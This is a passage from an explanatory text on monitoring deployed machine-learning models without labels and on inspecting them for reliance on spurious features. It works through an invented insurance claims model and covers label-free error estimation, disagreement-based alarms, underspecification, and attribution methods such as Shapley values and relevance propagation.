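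share of old cases with s(x) < t = share of old cases that the model gets wrong

and then calculates

estimated error on new cases = share of new cases with s(x) < t

If the claims model is wrong on 5% of old claims, the threshold t is the score that 5% of them fall below. If 8% of this week's claims score below t, the estimated error rate is 8%. The method requires only that the share of claims below t keep matching the error rate, even if the model is right on some of those claims and wrong on others above t.

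A toy model by Garg and colleagues shows how the match can hold even when a model relies on a spurious feature. In a version with invented numbers, the genuine evidence for the right answer varies evenly from 0 to 10, and a spurious signal adds 4 when it agrees with the right answer and subtracts 4 when it disagrees. The model is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence score is the total's distance from zero.

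When the signal agrees, the model is always right and the score is at least 4. When the signal disagrees, the model is wrong if the genuine evidence is below 4, which happens 40% of the time. If the signal disagrees in 5% of the old cases, the error rate is 2%, and the matching threshold is 2. The cases below that threshold are those where the signal disagrees and the evidence lies between 2 and 6. Half of them are right, but they are as numerous as the cases with evidence below 2, where the model is confidently wrong, so the total still matches the number of errors. If the signal later disagrees in half of all cases, the true error rate and the estimate both rise to 20%.

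The two halves balance only while the genuine evidence keeps the same spread. Suppose it weakens and ranges only from 0 to 5. The model is then wrong in 80% of the cases where the signal disagrees, but only 60% of those cases fall below the threshold. If the signal disagrees in half of all cases, the method estimates an error rate of 30% when the true rate is 40%.

The method's accuracy on real data depends heavily on the kind of change. In tests by Garg and colleagues on naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, its average error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for estimates based on average confidence. On a set of animal photographs, its average error was 4.2 points when the new pictures showed the same subtypes of animal as the training data, and 11.4 points when they showed new subtypes, such as unfamiliar dog breeds.

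Unfamiliar subtypes make monitoring difficult because they lower a model's accuracy without lowering its confidence to match. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares them with visible image damage, such as blur, that lowers accuracy by the same amount. Confidence fell by 17.3 points for damaged images but by only 9.9 for new subtypes.

Label-free methods do even worse when spurious correlations are strong. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these methods on 29 datasets, scoring each on how well it ranked a set of models by their true accuracy. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. Average thresholded confidence scored 0.95 on artificially damaged photographs but 0.22 on waterbirds pictured on land, one of the two mismatched groups in the bird task. On each of the three datasets with strong spurious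 correlations, at most one of the ten methods reached 0.7.

Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence causes the failure. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women, for instance, will confidently classify blond men as not blond. When they split a different dataset into groups that had no strong spurious correlation, the five methods they tried worked reasonably well, so small groups alone don't explain the failure. They tested how well the methods rank many models, but an operator usually follows one model over time, so the correlations don't measure how far off an operator's estimate would be.

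In the claims model, the estimated error rate can even fall while the true rate rises. Suppose again that the template's share triples, half of the template claims are still honest, and the model assigns high confidence to all of them. The 4,000 extra template claims a day then all score above the threshold, and they replace about 200 ordinary claims that would have scored below it. The estimate falls from 5% to 4.98%, while the true rate rises to 5.18%.

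### Disagreement between plausible versions

Many models can fit the same training data equally well. The training data probably determines the answer to a new case if these models all agree on it. If they contradict one another, at least some of them must be wrong, possibly including the deployed model.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a three-step alarm called D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring).

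1. **Train.** The builder trains a network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. Drawing from that range produces many plausible classifiers. The model's official answer comes from their average.
2. **Calibrate.** The operator takes a random batch of m known cases that the model was not trained on, and draws 5,000 versions of the model's answers to them. For each version, a computer finds the share of cases where its answer differs from the official one, and records the largest of the 5,000 shares. Repeating this with 1,000 batches gives a record of how large the maximum disagreement gets on familiar data. This step uses no labels.
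3. **Deploy.** The operator collects m new cases and calculates their maximum disagreement in the same way. An alarm follows if it reaches a high quantile of the record, such as the level that only 10% of the familiar batches reached.

In symbols, with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ for version k's answer to case i and ȳᵢ for the official answer,

φ = max over k of (1/m) × Σ [ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree. The alarm sounds when φ for the new batch is at least the (1 − α) quantile of the record, and α is the intended false-alarm rate.

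The maximum matters because if even one alternative fits the known data as well as the deployed model but disagrees with it on many new cases, we cannot tell from the known data which is right. Earlier methods searched for such an alternative by retraining, which required keeping the training data. D3M needs only the model and the record, which makes it practical for a hospital that may not keep patients' data on the device running the model.

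Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the model was known to do worse on the new data. The heart disease model was trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then applied to data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue, and the new images came from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

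| New cases per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 cases, the best rival method detected the heart disease shift 98% of the time and the CIFAR-10.1 shift 83% of the time, so D3M is more appealing for its convenience than for its sensitivity. D3M's results also varied widely in small batches, with a standard deviation between runs of 33 percentage points on heart disease with 50 cases.

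These detection rates are probably optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shift being tested. An operator who doesn't know what the next shift will be can't do that, and Nguyen and colleagues say that D3M is sensitive to its settings. They also counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on fresh familiar data was below 10%, and repeated the experiment until they had ten. An operator can apply the same check and discard a badly calibrated monitor.

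The fourth test used hospital records of more than 200,000 patients to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M, with its false-alarm level set at 5%, rarely raised an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85 to the new data. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods tested detected the change.

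The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for any given input stays the same, so it doesn't cover cases where the right answers change. Even when they stay the same, D3M can fail if some acceptable version disagrees with the model more on familiar data than any version does on the new data, because the new disagreement then doesn't stand out. In that situation, more cases don't help, and lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the detection rate. This failure is less likely with a more accurate model, because fewer alternatives fit the known data as well as it does.

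Rare features are also hard to detect from disagreement. A batch of 200 claims contains 0.4 template claims on average, and only 1.2 after the template's share triples. Even those claims add almost nothing to the disagreement if every plausible version has learned to treat the template as a sign of fraud.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle accuracy

Better statistics can't remove the need for assumptions when estimating accuracy without labels. Garg and colleagues prove that operators with labelled old data and unlabelled new data can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if their assumptions allow exactly one relation between inputs and correct answers in that data.

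Suppose two different relations both fit everything the operator knows. Consider a classifier that predicts "fraud" wherever the first relation makes fraud likelier than the second does, and "honest" everywhere else. This classifier is more accurate if the first relation holds than if the second does. The operator cannot tell from the data which one holds, and so cannot calculate the classifier's accuracy. Conversely, if only one relation is possible, the operator can use it to calculate any classifier's accuracy.

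The problem also arises outside classifiers built for a proof. If the 200 extra template claims in the window of 50,000 are all fraudulent, the claims model is right about 180 of them and wrong about 20. If they are all honest but otherwise look the same, those counts are reversed. The inputs, flags, confidence scores and disagreements are identical in both cases, so no label-free monitor can tell the cases apart.

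Different assumptions can also lead to different estimates from the same data. Suppose the model processes 1,000,000 claims a day and flags 100,000 of them, of which 60,000 are fraudulent. If it also misses 10,000 frauds, it makes 40,000 false alarms and 50,000 errors in total, an error rate of 5%. Now suppose the share of claims flagged rises from 10% to 12%.

- If the mix of claims has changed but a flagged claim is as likely to be fraudulent as before, 40% of the flags are still wrong and 1.1% of the unflagged claims are still frauds. The error rate is 0.12 × 40% + 0.88 × 1.1% = 5.8%.
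- If fraud has become more common but fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before, the model still flags 85.7% of frauds and 4.3% of honest claims. A flag rate of 12% then implies that 9.5% of claims are fraudulent, up from 7%, and the error rate is 5.2%.

Each estimate is correct under its own assumption, covariate shift or label shift. Garg and colleagues use these two assumptions to show that no single method can be right under both. To choose between the estimates, the operator needs outside knowledge, such as news of a fraud ring, or some new labels.

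### Setting thresholds and answering alarms

An insurer that tests 200 fields every day at the 1% level should expect an average of two false alarms a day, or about 60 a month, and staff will soon stop reading them. The alarms won't arrive evenly, because related fields tend to move together.

Operators can decide how many false alarms they will tolerate and divide that number among the tests. If they accept one a month across 200 daily tests, each test can have a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alarm, which raises the threshold from 2.6 standard deviations to 3.8. The template field would then trigger an alarm at 38 extra claims in a window of 50,000, instead of 26. The rise of 200 is still far above the threshold, while the change of 2.4 standard deviations in the share of claims flagged is even further below it than before.

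The number of tests has to include repeated tests of the same field. An insurer that tested every window of 50,000 claims would run 20 tests per field a day and, at the 1% level, get 40 false alarms a day. *What Changed?* (2026) warns that repeating an ordinary test on every block of data is invalid under continuous monitoring and, in borderline cases, produces confident alarms that are close to random.

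Very large samples create the opposite problem, because they make real but trivial changes statistically significant. On a day with 1,000,000 claims, a rise in the share flagged from 10% to 10.1% is 3.3 standard deviations, but the share may well differ by more than that between a Monday and a Sunday. The formula for z accounts only for random variation in which claims arrive. It is safer to base the threshold on changes seen on past days when the model was working normally, and to ignore changes too small to matter to the business.

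Reducing false alarms usually means missing more drift. *What Changed?* uses simulated data streams to examine several detectors that use labels to track a model's errors. Even with labels, two of them raised false alarms at every setting tried. Another avoided false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every drift in one set of streams. An operator can measure this trade-off by replaying old data with a known change added, such as a tripled template share, and checking whether the detector raises an alarm.

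Such a rehearsal is especially useful because there is little published evidence on how well monitoring works. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring in production, 39 of them websites for monitoring tools. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 9 evaluated monitoring in live use. Only two of the 94 covered changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers, which are the hardest changes to detect without labels.

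They also found that software does most of the detecting and notifying, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. Someone therefore has to be responsible for each alarm. An insurer could send it first to a named engineer, who checks for faults in the pipeline. If the data is sound, fraud investigators can label a few dozen of the claims that changed, which is enough to reveal an error rate as high as the template's. A manager with authority over the model then decides whether to send template claims to human reviewers while the builders look for the cause.

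Automatic retraining is a poor substitute for this investigation. In the simulations in *What Changed?*, some detectors that monitor a model's errors could be tuned to avoid false alarms on unchanging data. Those detectors still raised false alarms when only the inputs had changed and the model did not need retraining.

### Steady reliance on a spurious feature

Every monitor described here compares current data with reference data, so it can't detect a fault that is equally present in both. If the insurer takes its reference data from the claims model's first month in use, that data already includes the 900 wrong flags a day on honest template claims, and the monitors will raise no alarm about them as long as the claims stay the same. Tracking attributions (scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction) over time has the same limitation, because the scores don't change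 if the model keeps relying on a spurious feature to the same degree.

Using the training data as the reference would have produced an alarm, but only because the template's share happened to fall from 2% in training to 0.2% in use. In a window of 50,000 claims, that is a shortfall of 29 standard deviations. The insurer could easily have dismissed the alarm as a sign that an old form was going out of use. If the template had kept its 2% share and its 95% fraud rate, there would have been no alarm, and the model would have wrongly flagged just as many honest claims.

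Monitoring without labels can also miss a rise in errors. Suppose 2,000 claims a day still use the template, but the fraudulent share falls from a half to a tenth. The model's errors on those claims rise from 1,000 to 1,640 a day. If the model can't distinguish honest template claims from fraudulent ones, its inputs, flags and confidence don't change.

Even labels for every prediction might not expose a model's steady reliance on a spurious feature, as with the background rule for birds. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures made of two images, one above the other. In one dataset, the network had to tell whether the lower image showed a coat or a dress, and the upper image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the label. The network was right on 99.95% of new pictures of the same kind, but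 on only 50.8% when the researchers blanked out the digit. In another dataset, the upper image showed an aeroplane or a car, which are harder to tell apart than the clothes. That network was right on 99.1% of new pictures and 99.0% with the upper image blanked out, so the blanking itself did little harm.

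## Why output checks leave a need for inspection

Reviews and monitors work from what goes into a model and what comes out of it. That is enough to find many faults, but often not enough to find reliance on a spurious feature. The argument for looking further has four premises:

1. People can label only a small share of predictions. At ten minutes a claim, checking a full day's output of the invented claims model would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days.
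2. A right answer reached through a spurious feature looks like any other right answer. Each day the claims model correctly flags 900 fraudulent claims on the template, and a reviewer who checks one of them sees only a fraud that the model caught.
3. The cases that would expose the fault are rare or have yet to occur. Honest template claims are 0.1% of all claims, and a detector that has learned to recognise hospitals may do well until a new hospital starts using it.
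4. Reviewers cannot sample by a signal that nobody has named. An insurer that suspects the template can pull out the template claims, but one that doesn't has no reason to single them out.

If all four hold, operators need more than the predictions themselves to find out what those predictions depend on. Inspectability is the degree to which they can find this out. The argument also assumes that the fault does enough harm to be worth finding.

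A larger labelling budget would let reviewers check more predictions, but even labelling every prediction can fail to reveal that a model consistently relies on a spurious feature.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate the second premise with translation. A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to give the doctor a gender, and the masculine is a valid choice. A reader can't tell from the translation whether the model used the masculine as a grammatical default or because the doctors in its training data were men.

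### Models that score alike and work differently

The second premise matters more because there is usually more than one way to reach a high test score, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first released in 2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Builders tend to treat such models as interchangeable, but the models can behave differently in use, even when they come from runs of the same procedure, as Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* explains.

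Two such versions of the claims model can match closely. Suppose a second training run produces a version that ignores the template. On template claims, it catches 85.7% of frauds and wrongly flags 4.3% of honest claims, the same as the claims model's overall rates. The table compares the two versions' errors on template claims, with 2,000 claims in each column.

| | 100,000 test claims from the training period | One day of use |
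|---|---|---|
| Version that relies on the template | 280 errors | 1,000 errors |
| Version that ignores it | 276 errors | 186 errors |

On the test claims, the first version misses 190 frauds and wrongly flags 90 honest claims, for a total of 280 errors. The second misses 272 and wrongly flags 4, for a total of 276. Chance alone would move either total by about 15, so the builder can't tell from the difference of four which version is more accurate. In use, the first version makes more than five times as many errors on these claims as the second.

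An October 2026 study of two neural networks found a similar contrast in real data. Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained the networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns, which record how a material's crystals scatter X-rays. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, both networks had first learned from ordinary photographs, and one had then trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers fine-tuned both on the same 250 experimental patterns.

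Both networks were highly accurate in conventional tests. The one trained with simulated patterns based its estimates on the Bragg reflections, which the crystal structure produces. The other used background texture and pixel noise. Noise can predict the phases only if it was correlated with them in the data, perhaps because of how the measurements were made, and test patterns from the same source would contain the same correlation.

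The two networks were also trained differently, so this isn't a pure case of underspecification. The extra training stage seems to have steered one network towards the physics, which suggests a remedy. Accuracy on the usual tests would not have distinguished the networks. The researchers told them apart by testing their robustness and mapping which parts of each pattern they attended to.

### What a named suspect is worth

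An insurer that suspects the template can choose template claims to review. The model is wrong on half of those claims, so 200 reviews would find about 100 errors. A random sample of 500 claims would contain only 0.5 template errors on average, and finding 100 by random sampling would take about 100,000 reviews.

The 200 reviews would also put the error rate on template claims at 50%, give or take 7 percentage points, compared with 5% for claims overall. That estimate is precise enough to justify sending template claims to human reviewers the same week. Inspection identified the group, but people still had to label the claims to get these numbers.

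### What operators can inspect and the access it takes

Operators can look for a suspected spurious feature in four places: the training data, the model's responses to chosen inputs, the activity inside the model, and the training process. Each requires different access. Someone who runs the model on their own computers usually has more access than a customer of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers.

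| What to inspect | What it can reveal | Access required | Does a hosted model's customer have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Signals that predicted the label when the model learned | The data, or counts drawn from it | Rarely |
| Responses to chosen inputs | Whether changing a signal changes the prediction | Permission to submit inputs | Yes, within limits on price and volume |
| Internal activity | Patterns inside the model that accompany a signal | The model's weights (the numbers set in training) and the means to run it | Usually not |
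| Training process | When the model picked up a signal, and whether a retrained version does too | Training code, data, saved versions and computing power | No |

The training data is often the quickest place to start. A builder can calculate the fraud rate for every value of every recorded field, and a form template with a rate of 95% would stand out. Many legitimate signals, such as a claimant's record of past fraud, would stand out too, so someone would still have to judge which ones are spurious.

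Finding a shortcut in the data doesn't show that a model uses it. Lee, Liu and colleagues describe an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In popular datasets, models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. Later work found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on those one-sentence cues.

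An operator can test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the prediction changes. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the operator has to choose what to change. By inspecting internal activity, the operator may find a candidate signal that nobody had thought of. Retraining the model several times can show whether it regularly learns to use the signal from the data or did so by chance in one run, though for a large model this may cost more than the answer is worth.

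Suppose the insurer rents the claims model from a vendor. The insurer could copy 200 claims onto a different form and count how many flags change, but it would have reason to do this only if it already suspected the template. The vendor holds the training data and could find the 95% fraud rate with a simple count, so it is better placed to identify the fault, even though the insurer suffers from it.

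The insurer could narrow the gap through its contract by asking the vendor for fraud rates by field from the training data, accuracy in groups the insurer chooses, and notice before the model changes. It can also send the same few hundred claims every week and compare the answers, since a provider may replace a model without changing its name. If the hosted model is a language model, the insurer can ask it to explain an answer, but the explanation is also an output and may be wrong.

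Users of a model with downloadable weights can study its internal activity as closely as its builder can, but they often know little about its training data.

### Whether outcome trials are enough

Much of medicine works without the kind of understanding that inspection is meant to provide. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood after half a century of use. Treatments based on theory have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In a trial of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements, which were meant to prevent it, had more cancer and more deaths than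 the control group.

On this view, an operator should spend the inspection budget on a careful trial of outcomes. Some critics have called it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer a less accurate model because people can understand it, since that choice would harm patients whom the more accurate model would have helped.

A trial would measure the model's benefit better than any explanation could. The insurer could randomly assign claims to the model or to its old screening, then investigate a random sample from each group. But the result would be an average over the claims that arrived during the trial. A trial in the training period would have missed the later change in fraudsters' habits, which are much less stable than the body's response to aspirin. Even in medicine, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug, partly because trials are too small to reveal the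 rare ones.

The objection is strongest against the assumption that the fault is worth finding. If the cases that expose it are rare and each does little harm, a model with a proven average benefit may be good enough, whatever features it relies on. Outcome evidence alone is enough when correct answers arrive soon for all cases or a random sample, when conditions are stable or the operator can react quickly to a change, and when no small group bears most of the errors. A model that forecasts how many calls an insurer will get tomorrow meets all three requirements. The first premise fails for this model because every prediction can be checked against the actual number of calls the next day.

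Outcome evidence is insufficient for fraud screening, since few claims get a full investigation and honest claimants who use the template receive 900 wrong flags a day. It is also insufficient where the law or the operator's own rules forbid a signal, because using a forbidden signal can improve the average outcome.

A model can sometimes be both accurate and understandable. In the blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse...*, Jessica discusses a colleague's argument that simple models often predict as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful variables. The colleague suggests fitting several kinds of model to the same data. If many are about equally accurate, a simple, understandable model that does as well may well be among those not yet tried. One reader of the post was estimating the fire risk of electricity poles and found that a plain logistic regression, which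 adds up weighted inputs, did as well as much more complex models. An insurer's claims data consists partly of meaningful variables in tables, so the test is easy to try before building a model that needs special tools to inspect.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable models on other grounds, arguing that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate models that they cannot interpret. This gives designers a good reason to care about interpretability, since a model that doctors won't use helps nobody. But the argument is about whether people will accept a model, and they can accept one that is faulty.

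### Whether explanations mislead

A more troubling objection is that inspecting a model may leave operators worse off than not inspecting it. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's predictions. The simpler model can match nearly all of those predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. An operator who finds a wrong explanation plausible may review fewer predictions, and would then be less likely to discover that the original model is faulty or that the explanation is wrong.

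Some of the evidence for this comes from diffraction data like that in the Case Western study. In *SPEAR*, Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues (2026) studied attention weights, which set how much each part of an input counts at a given step in a network. Researchers often plot these weights as a map of which parts of the input were important to the network. Raghavan and colleagues warn that ordinary attention tends to settle on the most intense peaks in a pattern, whether or not they matter physically, and can shift unpredictably between similar samples. They obtained smoother and more physically sensible maps by constraining the weights during training, with no loss of accuracy, but an operator can't do that to a deployed model without retraining it. Their warning is also a reason to rely more on the Case Western robustness tests than on the attention maps.

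A correct observation about a network's internal activity can support two different conclusions. Lee, Liu and colleagues imagine training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to doctors in that data also responds to men, so we cannot tell from its activity whether the model infers gender from profession. Only examples of female doctors or of men who are not doctors can settle the question. The same paper rates four common families of methods by whether their claims can be proved wrong, can be reproduced, and can predict new behaviour. None clearly meets all three standards, and attention maps meet none.

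This doesn't make the four premises less true, but it weakens the inference from needing inspection to trusting the available methods. It matters most when operators treat explanations as conclusive. They can tolerate many mistakes if they treat each explanation as a suspicion to check.

Suppose an inspection of the claims model flags 20 suspicious signals, of which 19 are harmless and one is the template. The insurer uses its 500 labels to review 25 claims with each signal, and investigates further wherever it finds six or more errors. The template group would contain 12 or 13 errors on average and would reach that threshold 99.8% of the time. If the model is wrong on 5% of claims in the other groups, the chance that any of them would reach it is about 2%. The insurer would therefore almost certainly find the fault with one day's reviews, even though 19 of the 20 flagged signals were harmless.

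That calculation holds only if the template is on the list. If the inspection missed it, the 500 labels would reveal no fault and the insurer might conclude that the model was sound. Finding no faults in an inspection is therefore a poor reason to reduce random review, unless the same method has already found similar faults that were deliberately planted.

### Whether broad testing is cheaper

The remaining objection is that operators need to find unknown faults but may not need to look inside the model to do so. Its supporters can cite D'Amour and colleagues, whose remedy for underspecification, as Datanami (2020) reported, was stress tests designed for where and how each model will be used. Such tests measure behaviour directly and need no theory of how the network operates. A reader of Jessica's post similarly argued that the better people can test a system, the less they need to understand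 it.

Testing a model's responses to chosen inputs is a form of inspection, so this objection is about access to the model's internals, where it is fairly strong. It also weakens the fourth premise, because software can search through signals that nobody has singled out.

For example, software can take the 10,000 claims that the insurer labels in 20 days of random review and compute the error rate for every value of every recorded field. The template would then stand out without anyone thinking to sort the errors by it, because chance would almost never produce ten errors in 20 claims, even across thousands of comparisons. The insurer can also run the model on altered claims, which needs no labels. With 200 fields, it could take 500 claims, replace one field at a time with a value from another claim, and count how many predictions change. That would take 100,000 extra predictions, a tenth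 of a day's volume. For a model with a modest number of recorded fields, an operator should probably do both before paying for anything more elaborate.

The search becomes harder when signals act in combination. The same 200 fields form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples, and many of the altered claims would be nonsense, such as a windscreen repair on a house. Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning* quotes D'Amour and colleagues as calling the design of tests with good coverage of possible failures "a major challenge".

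Their paper describes three kinds of stress test: comparing accuracy across groups, testing on data from a changed source, and altering an input in a way that should not affect the answer. Someone has to choose the groups, the source or the alteration. If the data has recorded fields, software can go through them one by one. Photographs and scanned forms don't come with a list of features to test, so a metal token in the corner of an X-ray will not appear in any table of errors until someone notices that the model responds to that corner.

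## Inspecting which inputs drive the predictions

To notice something like the metal token on the X-rays, an operator needs to know which parts of an input a prediction depended on. Some models show this directly, but for others software has to estimate it, and the estimates can mislead.

### Models that people can read

A generalized additive model gives each input field its own curve and adds up the results:

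score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a starting score, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points that field j adds or subtracts at its current value. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is usually the logarithm of the odds, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of −2.2, for example, means a probability of about 10%. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of fields. The prediction depends only on these terms, so a person can inspect the whole model by looking at each one.

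Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. Hospitals wanted to admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

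A project in the mid-1990s had already run into this problem. One of its systems learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk. The project's neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for instance about pregnant women, who may also get more aggressive treatment. The additive model later gave some support to this worry, because it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The earlier project had missed these patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause.

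An additive model is easy to correct once someone has spotted such a curve. Suppose a patient's other fields put the risk at 10%, and asthma subtracts 0.3 points, which lowers the prediction to 7.6%. A doctor can set the asthma curve to zero, which restores the 10%, or redraw it so that asthma adds 0.3 points, which gives 13%. Neither edit changes the other curves. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for making such edits on screen. In the paper's example, a doctor smooths the predicted risk so that it rises gradually between the ages of 81 and 87. The tool shows how each edit changes accuracy and which patients it affects, and it keeps a history so that users can undo changes.

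A sensible correction can make the model look less accurate on the accuracy display, because the asthma patients in the test data also went to intensive care. Whether a curve needs correcting also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original pneumonia model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get. That model still needs correcting before it is used to guide their care.

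The curves also don't show causation. If a builder removed the asthma field and refitted the model, the curves for related fields, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect. Setting the asthma curve to zero without refitting avoids this, but doesn't remove any effect that the related curves already include.

In the pneumonia study, the additive model was readable and still ranked patients by risk slightly better than two methods that combine many decision trees. But a second model, which predicted returns to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, too many to study closely. An additive model also needs fields that mean something to people. In the invented claims model, a reviewer would notice the curve for the template field at once, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel in a photograph would be useless.

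### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

For other models, software can calculate attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. One widely used rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. In attribution, the players are the input fields and the payoff is the model's output.

Let v(S) be the score when the fields in a set S have their actual values and the rest have typical values. With n fields, the Shapley value of field i is

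φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of fields in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out field i. This is the same as switching the fields from typical to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in score when field i's turn comes.

Suppose the claims model gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and only two fields affect this claim's score: the claim uses the template, and the customer bought the policy recently.

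| Fields at their actual values | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Template only | 70 |
| New policy only | 20 |
| Both | 90 |

The template adds 60 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 65. The new policy adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the 80-point difference between the typical score and the actual one.

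The result depends on what "typical values" means. Suppose each form also carries a version number, which the model does not read. If software fills in missing fields at random from other claims, the version number gets a value of zero, as it should, but the model has to score impossible claims, such as a template with another form's number. If the software instead fills in only values that fit the known fields, the version number identifies the template. If the score is then 10 when neither is known and 90 when either is, each gets a value of 40, and the version number appears to affect the score even though the model does not read it.

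Exact calculation is impossible for most models because 200 fields form about 10⁶⁰ sets, so software tries a sample of orders. At 1,000 model runs per claim, attributions for 5,000 claims would take 5 million runs, five times the claims model's daily workload.

With access to a network's weights, an operator can use faster methods. The simplest takes the gradient, which is how much the score would change if one input value changed slightly. It can miss an important input: if the template has pushed the score to a ceiling, a slight change has no effect and the gradient is zero. A method called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. Another, integrated gradients, adds them up along a path from a baseline input b to the actual input x:

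attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's score. For photographs the baseline is often an all-black picture. Black pixels then always get an attribution of zero, even if the model relies on a black mark.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

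Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to it. A neuron with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same down to the pixels, where software can display it as a heatmap. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show heatmaps for a model trained to recognise smiles, using pictures whose watermark was usually bolder when the person smiled. The heatmaps highlight the watermark, and in some pictures they give the mouth no weight at all.

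*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of text classifiers, notes that different attribution methods often explain the same input differently. If an operator tries several methods and keeps the most plausible explanation, the choice mostly reflects what the operator finds plausible rather than which inputs drive the prediction.

### Summarising thousands of attributions

Nobody can look at a million attributions a day, so reading them one at a time has the same problem as reviewing every prediction. Delzer and Bender add that a model may rely on a spurious feature even when a series of its heatmaps looks sensible, because a heatmap of an image without that feature can't show that reliance.

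Unlike a search for errors, attributions can expose a bad reason behind a right answer. A random sample of 500 claims has a 63% chance of including at least one template claim, and a 39% chance of including at least one that the model got wrong. Attributions can also reveal the template in data from the training period, when 95% of flags on template claims were correct.

Averages hide rare signals, though they are the obvious summary for tabular data. Suppose the template adds 65 points to each of the 2,000 claims a day that use it and nothing to the others. Averaged over all claims, its contribution is 0.13 points, so a routine field that moves every claim by 2 points looks 15 times as important. Ranking fields by their largest contribution to any case would put the template near the top. Caruana and colleagues suggest this ordering, among others, for additive models with too many terms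 to read.

Photographs need a different approach, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) introduces Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person need only look at a few from each group.

1. Software computes a heatmap for every picture of one class, such as "horse", using relevance propagation.
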